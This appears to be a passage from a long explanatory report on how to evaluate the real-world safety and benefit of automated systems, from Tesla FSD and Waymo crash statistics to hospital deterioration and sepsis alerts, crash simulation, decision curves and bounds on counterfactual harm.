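Tesla supplements the fleet data with tests by its engineering drivers in Europe, who drove 793,000 miles on FSD without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. These tests add little evidence because, at the North American rate, manually driven Teslas would have had about 0.4 major collisions over that distance. Having none was therefore the most likely result with or without FSD.

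Drivers also often correct FSD's mistakes, so even a perfect comparison would not show how safe it would be on its own.

### Tesla's comparison with the average American car

Tesla bases its boldest claims on a different comparison. In July 2025 its finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, and the company now says seven times. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten said it amounted to misleading marketing.

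The largest error they found is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint went off, but took the US average from federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the US average, and the factor of ten fell to about three. He did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the other problems remained. The figures he corrected also included Autopilot, Tesla's simpler motorway system. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from its figures but still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

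Vehicle age matters here too, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8. Tesla's own figures show how large the effect could be. Among Teslas driven on motorways without FSD, early cars that lacked active safety features had 0.643 major collisions per million miles, three times the rate of manually driven cars that had those features.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it explains some of its choices on its safety page. It preferred the tow-away data because other federal data cover either mostly minor crashes or only fatal ones. This doesn't answer the objection, because according to Reuters the tow-away data also show which crashes set off airbags. Tesla also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, so not every error favours FSD.

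The federal data don't separate motorways from other roads in the same way Tesla does, so Tesla assumed that the average American car has the same share of its crashes on motorways as a manually driven Tesla. Tesla also estimates that FSD could save over 32,000 lives a year. This estimate assumes that every US vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, is replaced by a Tesla with FSD.

Another objection is that Tesla counts too few collisions against FSD. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. As Senator Markey's office argues, dangerous behaviour by the system can force a driver to take over moments before a crash. This objection applies to both comparisons. But the shorter window is unlikely to explain the whole 49% difference within Tesla's fleet, because that would require about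 350 more major collisions between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD went off, nearly as many as the 382 Tesla counted.

| Objection | Comparison with the US average | Comparison with manually driven Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes against tow-away crashes | Applies | Does not apply |
| Newer cars against the whole US fleet | Applies | Does not apply, but Teslas using FSD may still be newer than the others |
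| Five-second window | Applies | Applies |
| FSD used in easier conditions | Applies | Applies, even within one type of road |
| Different drivers | Applies | Applies |
| Crashes that send no data | Applies | Largely cancels out if both groups lose data equally often |

Using Tesla's figures from November 2025, Koopman calculated that FSD's claimed advantage on motorways falls from 5.9 times to 1.8 times when the baseline is a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. He concluded that FSD may or may not be more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions. He also objected that Tesla had not clearly defined a motorway. Tesla's European file now defines one as a high-speed road with limited access.

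Koopman's strongest remaining point may be that Tesla publishes no figures for deaths. Tesla says this is because its cars' automatic records don't show whether anyone was hurt. Koopman replies that the company could use lawsuits and its own insurance data.

### The European figures and the approval decision

European customers have used FSD since April 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives Tesla's results from five countries up to late August. Cars using FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres, and manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 627 in 1,296 million. Tesla describes this as 4.1 times fewer crashes.

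Adjusting for the greater use of FSD on motorways lowers the figure to about 3.4. With only 12 collisions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.5, allowing for chance alone. Tesla had reported a factor of 5.2 in July, when it had less data.

NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that Tesla's first letter to the RDW included a link to its safety report. The RDW defended its approval, saying that Tesla's data were not misleading and that it had also done its own tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). It added that Dutch Teslas with the system had covered 24 million kilometres without significant incidents. At the rate Tesla later reported for FSD in Europe, about three collisions would be expected over that distance, so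 either the cars had fewer collisions than expected by chance or the RDW does not count every collision as significant.

As of early December 2026, the EU had not decided whether to approve the system in all member states. A European Commission spokesperson said the meeting expected to consider it had moved to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that a vote that day is possible but not certain.

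EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software needs the votes of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Twelve countries have recognised the Dutch approval so far. Germany has not, although its transport minister supports fast approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France rejected the then-current version in July. If the vote fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

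Tesla has already changed the system to meet objections. It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, it can exceed the speed limit by at most 10% instead of 50%, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. According to a Commission letter cited by Jakobi, everyone involved still considers further technical changes necessary. The version the EU may approve will therefore differ from the one behind most of the crash figures. Lower speeds would probably make it safer, but the figures cannot show by how much.

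### Waymo's human benchmarks

One of the hardest problems in this comparison is that drivers can switch the system off when the road gets difficult. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in 11 US metropolitan areas, avoids this problem because its cars have no driver who can do so, and every mile and every crash counts toward the system's record.

Waymo still chooses where its cars go, so it needs a suitable human benchmark. According to Reuters, it compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for the types of roads and neighbourhoods its cars use. It makes separate comparisons for airbag crashes and serious injuries. It also works with outside researchers to publish the results in peer-reviewed journals, while Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret. Koopman considers Waymo's benchmark much more nuanced than Tesla's, and cites Waymo's claim that its cars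 have 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers.

This is a better design, but not a randomised trial. The human-driven cars in those cities are presumably older than Waymo's on average, so part of the difference may come from newer brakes and sensors. Waymo's results also can't show whether FSD is safe, because the two systems differ and FSD has a human supervisor.

Some critics are not convinced by the robotaxi figures either. Senator Markey's office cites a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper, whose title says that "we still don't know" if robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The senators also point out in their letter that NHTSA does not require companies to have their safety statistics independently checked. Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. The letter cites a report that five Waymos blocked emergency crews during a shooting, which could delay help for the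 victims but would not count as a crash.

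## Using score thresholds, staged introductions and simulation

The crash comparisons are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Many other systems intervene according to a rule that an evaluator can look up. A hospital's software may alert staff only when a score reaches a set value, or only after the date a ward starts using it. Either rule can create a comparison group without random assignment. Where no comparison group exists, engineers can sometimes simulate what would have happened otherwise.

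### Cases on either side of a cut-off

Suppose the invented hospital's software sends an alert when a patient's risk score reaches 60. A patient who scores 60.1 is hardly sicker than one who scores 59.8, but only the first sets off an alert. If outcomes jump at 60, the alert is probably the reason. Statisticians call this comparison *regression discontinuity*.

The evaluator fits one line to the outcomes on each side of the cut-off, giving more weight to the closest cases, and measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Simply comparing everyone above the cut-off with everyone below it would be misleading, because outcomes usually get worse as scores rise. Using a wider band of scores adds patients but makes them less similar, so the answer depends more on whether the lines have the right shape.

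Staff also treat some patients without an alert and ignore some alerts. The formula therefore divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatment:

Effect at the cut-off = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (X₊ − X₋)

Y₊ and Y₋ are the event rates just above and just below the cut-off, and X₊ and X₋ are the shares of patients whom staff treat there. Suppose that just below the cut-off, staff treat 20% of patients and 14% of all patients deteriorate. Just above it, staff treat 80% and 11% of all patients deteriorate. The effect is −3/0.6 = −5, so treatment lowers the deterioration rate by 5 percentage points among patients whom staff treat because of the alert. This assumes that the alert works only through the treatment. If nurses also check flagged patients more often, some of the benefit comes from the checking.

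The method fails if people can push a case across the cut-off. A nurse who knows that a score of 60 brings help might record a slightly worse assessment for a patient who worries her, and the patients just above 60 would then be sicker than those just below. Warning signs include an unusual cluster of scores just above the cut-off and a jump at the cut-off in something the alert cannot have changed, such as the patients' ages. The evaluator must also check that no other rule takes effect at the same score, or they would attribute that rule's effect to the alert.

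### Deleted comments on Facebook

A platform can't easily run an experiment that leaves threats online at random. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used Facebook's score thresholds instead. The platform's software scored comments for violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, the software hid it from readers who kept the default settings. If it scored above a higher threshold, the software deleted it and warned the author.

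The data covered 412 million comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. For each thread and each author, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 5 percentage points of a threshold. The main analyses of deletion included about 191,000 short threads (those with at most 20 comments before the selected one) and about 162,000 authors without recent violations.

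| What the researchers counted afterwards | Average just below the deletion threshold | Estimated effect of deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Comments in short threads that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Authors' comments and posts over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Authors' comments that Facebook hid or deleted over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |

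Some of the drop in rule-breaking came from authors writing less, but the table implies that the share of what they wrote that Facebook acted on also fell, from about 1.8% to 1.3%. After 28 days the authors were posting at close to their old rate, but they still broke the rules less. Other people in the short threads also broke the rules less often.

Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, but the interval runs from 3.0 fewer violations to 7.6 more, so it could have worked as well there as in shorter ones. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what people wrote later. Most comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deleting a comment that would otherwise have stayed fully visible.

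Scores did not cluster at the thresholds, and authors on either side had behaved alike beforehand, so the design passed its checks. My main doubt is about the outcome measure, which counts only the violations Facebook caught. An author who learned to word threats so that the software missed them would appear to have stopped making them.

### Why the answer holds only near the cut-off

An explicit death threat scores much higher than a comment that barely crosses the deletion threshold, and its author may ignore a warning. Facebook left up few comments that score that high, so there is little to compare the deleted ones with. Likewise, if 60 of the invented hospital's 600 flagged patients score near the cut-off, an effect of 5 percentage points among them means 3 fewer deteriorations. The other 540 could have benefited more or not at all.

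A later hospital study has the same limitation. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index on four general wards at Stanford Hospital. The index combines 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist.

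Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the cut-off. At the cut-off, the alert reduced escalations (calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The same analysis of patients whose scores staff never saw found no significant change at the cut-off, as expected if the alert caused the reduction.

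The result is still fragile, because the interval included zero when the bands were wider than 9 points on either side. The estimate for deaths alone was close to zero, but it was compatible with an effect of about 6 points in either direction. Escalations are also partly staff decisions, so if a team managed a patient on the ward because of the checklist, she would count as a success whether or not she was any healthier.

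Gallo and colleagues note that staff may already recognise the patients with the highest scores as deteriorating, and those with low scores may have little to gain. Their study can't test either idea, but it does estimate the effect at the cut-off, which is what a hospital needs to know if it is considering moving the cut-off by a point or two. Moving it and repeating the analysis would gradually show how the benefit varies with risk.

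### Before and after an introduction

Hospitals more often compare outcomes before and after they introduce a system. A staged introduction helps to separate the system's effect from other changes, because some hospitals are still waiting while others have started. In this invented example, the figures are death rates among high-risk patients:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that start using the alert | 23% | 18% | −5 points |
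| Hospitals still waiting | 22% | 19% | −3 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison attributes all 5 points to the alert. Subtracting the change at the waiting hospitals leaves 2. This calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that, without the alert, death rates would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption is probably wrong if the two groups' death rates were already diverging before the alert arrived.

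Unless the order is randomized, as it was in the Saudi sepsis trial, the first hospitals to adopt a system are often the keenest or the best staffed, and they might have improved without it.

### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, uses the same Epic index as Stanford but sends its alerts straight to the rapid response team. Nahass and colleagues published a study of this system in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Before the system was introduced, 23.1% of these patients died in hospital, compared with 18.6% afterwards. The risk-adjusted odds of death were 18% lower.

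The unadjusted percentages give a reduction in the odds of about 24%, so adjusting for the measured differences removed roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement. Unmeasured differences could account for more of it.

The hospitals were also changing in other ways. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, from the nursing leadership organisation AONL, mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. Becker's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the group was still moving its hospitals to Epic's records system. The flagship hospital piloted the index, and the other ten then adopted it quickly. A fast introduction may be good for patients, but it leaves little time to compare hospitals that have the index with those that do not.

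Becker's also reported the group's early estimate that the tool had saved about 100 lives. Any such estimate depends on how many deaths one would have expected without the tool.

The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and automatic calls to the response team. That explanation is reasonable, so a hospital that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same result. If a hospital hires more critical-care nurses in the month it switches on an alert, no before-and-after comparison within that hospital can separate their effects.

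Calls to the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays. At Stanford, a fall in such calls counted as a benefit, but in New Jersey the calls are part of the intervention, so the increase shows only that staff were using the system. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, takes as proof that earlier visits prevent unnecessary transfers. However, the figures would look much the same if many of the extra visits were to patients who would not have needed intensive care anyway.

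### When the diagnosis changes

An alert can also change which patients are counted as having the disease. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* is a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a model that warned nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. The study covers 6,217 patients with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a 17% relative reduction in deaths in this study, adjusted for patient mix, patient numbers, season and long-term trend.

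Those adjustments deal with several of the usual problems, but they may not account for a change in who gets diagnosed. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and 20 of them die. An alert then leads doctors to test more people, and they find 20 additional mild cases, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 20% to 16.7%, a relative reduction of 17%, even though the same number of people die. To check for this, an evaluator can count deaths among all patients, or apply a fixed definition of sepsis that does not depend on what doctors order. The New Jersey study could have a similar problem, because nurses who take measurements more often may catch more brief rises in the score, which would bring milder cases into the high-risk group.

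The review is more critical of another sepsis study, which found 18.7% fewer deaths among patients when staff confirmed their alerts within three hours. Staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or when the shift is well staffed, and both affect survival regardless of the alert.

### Epic's sepsis model after launch

The 2026 preprint *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* counts outcomes among all inpatients, so a change in which patients are counted as having sepsis does not skew the comparison. It compares two sets of hospital encounters: 86,884 from before clinicians could see the scores from Epic's sepsis model and 14,254 from after. Models trained on the earlier patients predicted how the later patients would have fared without the alerts.

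| Outcome in the later period | Expected without the alerts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Long hospital stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

This requires that a patient with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same prospects in both periods. There is good reason to doubt that, because the later period runs only from 21 August to 26 December 2024 and misses the worst months of winter, while the earlier one includes a whole winter.

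The size of the effect is also suspicious. Deaths among all inpatients were a third lower than expected, though most inpatients do not have sepsis. If half of the deaths involved sepsis, the alerts would have had to prevent two-thirds of those to account for the whole drop. Sepsis also became less common after the launch. Earlier treatment might stop some infections from turning into sepsis, but a healthier group of patients would produce the same decline.

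The number of patient encounters also fell, from about 195 a day in the earlier period to about 111 in the later one. A hospital system rarely loses over 40% of its inpatients, so the two periods may not have counted the same kinds of stay. For example, if long stays still in progress in late December were missing, both deaths and long stays would appear to fall. This comparison is far too weak to support the preprint's conclusion that the model is safe and effective.

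### Replaying a crash

Simulation supplies the missing outcome for one case at a time. Engineers work out the speed and path of each vehicle in a recorded crash, then simulate it to check that the result matches the real crash. Then they add the braking system and run the simulation again. If the vehicles still collide, engineers can convert the lower impact speed into a lower risk of injury.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* uses a 2025 test set of this kind from a German database that records more than 2,500 details of each crash. The researchers selected the relevant types of collision, which left 925 crashes ready to simulate, representing about 3% of Germany's injury crashes.

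Engineers can replay crashes that happened without the system to find which ones it would have prevented and which it would not. These replays cannot reveal crashes the system would cause on drives that were otherwise safe, such as when it brakes for a shadow and the car is hit from behind. To find those, engineers would have to replay ordinary drives too.

A replayed recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to the change. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle stays on its recorded path.

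Near-crashes are harder. If a car braked itself in time, the recording shows the outcome with the system, and the engineers have to invent a driver to find out what would have happened without it. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h when a stationary vehicle comes into view 40 metres ahead. The system brakes after half a second and stops the car 5 metres short. With equally hard braking, the result without the system depends entirely on how fast the driver would have reacted:

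| Assumed reaction time | Outcome without the system | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Stops 5 metres short | Needless intervention |
| 1 second | Hits at 32 km/h | Save |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits at 56 km/h | Save |
| 2 seconds | Hits at 72 km/h | Save |

All four reaction times are plausible for some drivers. *Will it stop?* (2026), which tested emergency braking in passenger cars, in effect uses the last row. When the system failed and the safety driver had to step in, the paper estimated the risk of injury as if the car had hit at its original speed. This is the worst case, but it does happen, as with the driver in San Antonio who never braked.

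A badly chosen driver model can also make every system look useless. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated one car following another, copied the simulation at chosen moments, and made the leading car brake in the copy. The first version used a standard model of the following driver. It produced no collisions because that model keeps a very large gap, so a braking system would have had nothing to prevent. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive, in 700 scenarios and 4,200 braking runs.

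*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) leaves the driver out of its simulations, and cites earlier research showing that the choice of driver model greatly affects the estimated benefit. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) simulates what could have happened if Waymo's test drivers had not taken over. It warns that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some cases that looked harmless might have ended in a collision.

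It suggests giving a range of human responses, each with a probability. In the example above, suppose 40% of drivers would react in half a second, 40% in one second, 15% in one and a half and 5% in two. There is then a 60% chance that the system prevented a crash. Reporting that chance is more accurate than recording a "save", provided the percentages come from measurements of real drivers.

Evaluators should also check simulated benefits against real crashes once enough cars have the system. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) cites a 2012 simulation by Kusano and Gabler of 1,396 reconstructed crashes, in which collision warning and braking systems prevented 3.2% to 7.7% of the crashes. Later studies of cars on the road found that those with emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes. The systems and the crashes differ, so the comparison is not a fair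 test of the simulation, but nobody should have treated the early figures as a forecast.

The three designs suit different gaps in the evidence:

| Design | What it makes visible | What it leaves unseen | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | The average effect on cases near the cut-off | The effect on cases far above it, and the benefit of alerts for cases far below it | Many records, of which few are usable (963 of 9,938 patients at Stanford), but no extra withholding |
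| Staged introduction | The average effect of the software together with the training and staffing that come with it | The effect of the software alone, and other changes that began at the same time | Good records from before the start, and a delay for the sites that wait |
| Simulation | How one recorded crash or near-crash could have ended, under stated assumptions | How people would really have responded, and harms on drives nobody replays | A detailed reconstruction of each case and a realistic model of drivers, but no risk to anyone |

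## Weighing benefits against harms and burdens

Suppose a very large trial shows that the invented hospital's system cuts deteriorations from 200 to 180 per 10,000 patients. The hospital still has to decide whether 20 fewer deteriorations are worth 600 alerts and the treatments that follow them.

### Alerts per prevented event

The simplest approach is to divide the burden by the net benefit. The system issues 600 alerts to prevent a net 20 deteriorations, or 30 alerts for each deterioration prevented.

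Someone promoting the system might instead divide by the 30 patients it saves and report 20 alerts per save, which leaves out the 10 patients it harms. A system that saved 30 patients and harmed 30 would also need 20 alerts per save, but it would prevent no harm overall. A hospital that counted every flagged patient who stayed well as a save would report 1.2 alerts per save.

The average number of alerts per prevented deterioration is a poor guide to where to set the alert threshold. Suppose the 300 highest-scoring alerts prevent a net 18 deteriorations and the other 300 prevent 2. Preventing one deterioration takes about 17 alerts in the first group and 150 in the second, so the hospital might reasonably raise the threshold to exclude the second group.

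The figure is also hard to interpret when the effect is uncertain. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the range was from one treatment failure prevented for every 77 patients to one extra failure for every 1,000. That range includes zero effect, at which the number of patients per prevented failure is infinite. Evaluators should therefore report the difference in event rates, with its range, next to any such figure.

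Whether the benefit justifies 30 alerts depends on the burden each one creates. The burden is small if a nurse spends two minutes at the bedside, but perhaps not if every alert leads to a course of strong antibiotics.

### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, puts correct and needless interventions on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that the doctor chooses a threshold, the lowest risk at which treatment seems worthwhile. A doctor who chooses 5% would accept up to 19 needless treatments to reach one patient who would otherwise deteriorate, and so judges missing that patient to be 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

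Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of flagged patients who would deteriorate without treatment, FP is the number who would not, N is the number of all patients, and t is the threshold. For the invented hospital at a 5% threshold, the net benefit is 0.012 − 0.048 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.0095. Correctly flagging 95 of the 10,000 patients with no false alarms would give the same net benefit. The count of 120 correct flags has to come from something like a silent run.

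*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick way to check such results. A system beats treating nobody if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and beats treating everybody if the rate among unflagged patients is below it. Here those rates are 20% and 0.85%, so the system is the best of the three options for any threshold between them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that researchers always report a measure of this kind.

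Net benefit scores predictions on the assumption that acting on them helps, so at a 5% threshold it would still be 0.0095 even if the treatment saved nobody.

Vickers and colleagues reply that the threshold should already reflect how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Only patients with a risk above 10% should take it, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug worked twice as well, the threshold would be 5%.

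In the invented hospital, treatment prevents a quarter of the deteriorations that would otherwise happen (30 of 120) but causes deterioration in 2.1% of the patients who didn't need it (10 of 480). These effects cancel out for a patient with a 7.7% risk, so a 5% threshold is too low even without counting cost or discomfort. With a 7.7% threshold, the net benefit is 0.008. A quarter of that is 0.002, which equals the 20 fewer deteriorations per 10,000 patients. Net benefit can therefore give the right answer, but only if the treatment's effects are already known.

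### Net benefit from a trial

A trial measures the effect directly. Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, propose a second formula for this purpose:

Net benefit = decrease in event rate − treatment rate × T

T is the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept the treatment. If T is 5%, the patient considers an event 20 times as bad as the treatment's side effects, cost and inconvenience. The invented hospital then scores 0.002 − 0.06 × 0.05 = −0.001, which is as bad as 10 extra deteriorations per 10,000 patients.

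The two formulas lead to opposite conclusions at 5% because that figure is a patient's risk of deteriorating in the first and the amount by which treatment must lower that risk in the second. The hospital's system prevents one event per 30 alerts, so its benefits and harms balance when T is 1/30, or 3.3%. The system is therefore worth having only if a deterioration is more than 30 times as bad as a treatment.

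A strategy can have a higher net benefit than another even if more patients die under it. In an example from the 2007 paper, 400 of 1,000 cancer patients die if none have chemotherapy, and 350 die if all of them do. If a model chooses who gets it, 650 have chemotherapy and 355 die. Using the model therefore leads to five more deaths than treating everyone, but spares 350 people the treatment. At a T of 5%, the net benefit is 0.0125 for the model and 0 for treating everyone.

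People also differ in how much benefit they would need to accept a treatment. Vickers and colleagues tested a real model for bowel cancer and found that it helped patients with moderate views of chemotherapy. On average, it harmed those who would accept chemotherapy for a tiny benefit and those who would demand a very large one.

Neither formula includes alert fatigue unless someone adds it. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find a single case, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the formula's result. If the hospital's staff answered 500, the first formula's result would fall from 0.0095 to 0.0075. The 500 is a judgment, but skipping the subtraction means assuming that the system takes no effort to run.

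Staff time is also limited, so *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life care outcomes* bases the threshold on the share of patients whose alerts staff can handle. It also accounts for clinicians who would have acted without an alert, which lowers the estimated benefit.

Harm to other patients is harder to count, and even a trial can miss it. Suppose alerts draw nurses away from the other patients on a ward. If the trial randomises individual patients, those in both groups get less attention, so comparing the groups won't show the harm, whereas randomising whole wards would.

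### How many patients did the system save, and how many did it harm?

We can't tell from the trial's two event rates how many saves and caused harms make up the net 20, but the rates do limit the possibilities. Let P, B and H be the shares of patients in the preventable, backlash and hopeless response types defined earlier. Here the types describe the effect of the whole system, so H includes the cases it misses.

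1. Without the system, preventable and hopeless patients deteriorate, so P + H = 2.0%.
2. With the system, backlash and hopeless patients deteriorate, so B + H = 1.8%.
3. Subtracting gives P − B = 0.2%.
4. None of these shares can be negative. If B is 0, then P is 0.2%, its lowest possible value. If H is 0, then P is 2.0% and B is 1.8%, their highest possible values.

| Per 10,000 patients | Saved | Harmed | Deteriorate either way | Deteriorations without the system | Deteriorations with it |
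|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 20 | 0 | 180 | 200 | 180 |
| The invented hospital | 30 | 10 | 170 | 200 | 180 |
| Most possible | 200 | 180 | 0 | 200 | 180 |

Tian and Pearl (2000) give the general rule in *Probabilities of Causation*. If p₀ is the event rate without the intervention and p₁ is the rate with it, the share saved is at least the larger of 0 and p₀ − p₁, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. The share harmed is the share saved minus (p₀ − p₁).

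A larger trial would not narrow these limits, because they already assume that the trial measured both rates perfectly. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that data can determine the share of people harmed only in extreme cases, where the outcome under one of the two options is certain for each kind of person. In his example, half of a website's users click whichever of two designs they see. Changing the design may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop.

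The bottom row of the table is medically implausible. Frail patients tend to do badly with or without treatment, so some almost certainly deteriorate either way. But this judgment comes from background knowledge, since the trial's two rates are equally compatible with every row.

The limits also apply to individual cases. If a patient deteriorated without the system, the chance that the system would have prevented the deterioration is at least 10% (0.2/2.0) and could be as high as 100%. In the invented hospital it is 15% (30 of 200). Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm. If the comparison is fair, an increase that large guarantees a chance above 50% that the exposure caused the harm. The hospital's two rates differ by only a ninth, which is far too little to establish whether the system would have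 helped a particular patient.

### What narrows the limits

The easiest improvement is to record silent alerts in the control group. If the system affects only the patients it flags, the evaluator can ignore the other 9,400 patients. Of the 600 flagged, 120 deteriorate without treatment and 100 with it, so the system saves between 20 and 120 patients and harms between 0 and 100.

Dividing patients by what staff know about them can help further, as Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, and Kallus both show. Suppose 100 of the flagged patients have failing kidneys:

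| Flagged patients | Deteriorate without treatment | Deteriorate with treatment | Saved | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with failing kidneys | 10 | 18 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 18 |
| 500 others | 110 | 82 | 28 to 110 | 0 to 82 |
| All 600 | 120 | 100 | 28 to 120 | 8 to 100 |

The hospital now knows that treatment harms at least 8 patients, and it knows which group to stop treating. The average did not show this, much as the overall result of the Yale kidney-injury trial did not show the higher death rate at two hospitals. The upper limit on harm is still 100 patients, and it would fall only if the hospital could identify patients who were very likely to deteriorate without treatment. For example, if 90% of a group would deteriorate untreated, treatment can harm at most 10% of that group.

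Records of what people choose for themselves can narrow the limits too. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) discusses an invented example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, in which a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points in a trial. That result alone is compatible with the drug harming nobody. But the trial shows how all men fare on the drug, and records from outside the trial show how the men who choose it fare, so we can subtract to find how the drug would affect the men who avoid it. It would raise their death rate by 70 points. They make up 30% of the men, so the drug would kill 21% of all men if everyone took it.

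Real data will rarely give such an exact answer. The answer is exact here because every man who avoids the drug would certainly die if he took it, and every man who chooses it would certainly die without it. Sarvet and Stensrud describe these patients as "exceptionally adept" at avoiding certain death.

Assumptions can also narrow the limits. If we assume that treatment never makes a patient worse, the system saves exactly 0.2% of patients. Tian and Pearl show that trial data and ordinary records together can sometimes disprove this assumption. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of what causes what can narrow the limits.

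### Should harming a patient count for more than failing to save one?

Researchers disagree about whether these unobservable harms should guide decisions at all. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that AI systems need to take them into account. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments:

| | Cured | Other patients | Survive | Saved | Harmed |
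|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 60% | No effect on 40% | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | Kills 20% | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The two treatments have the same survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say doctors would prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. They define harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, such as no treatment. They subtract λ times the expected harm from each option's score, where λ measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 80 and treatment 2 scores 70.

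Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, raise several objections to this kind of reasoning, although they were answering other researchers who use a similar definition. They contrast that definition with an *interventionist* one, which counts a treatment as harmful if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it. Experiments can measure this directly, and the interventionist definition rates the two treatments above as equal.

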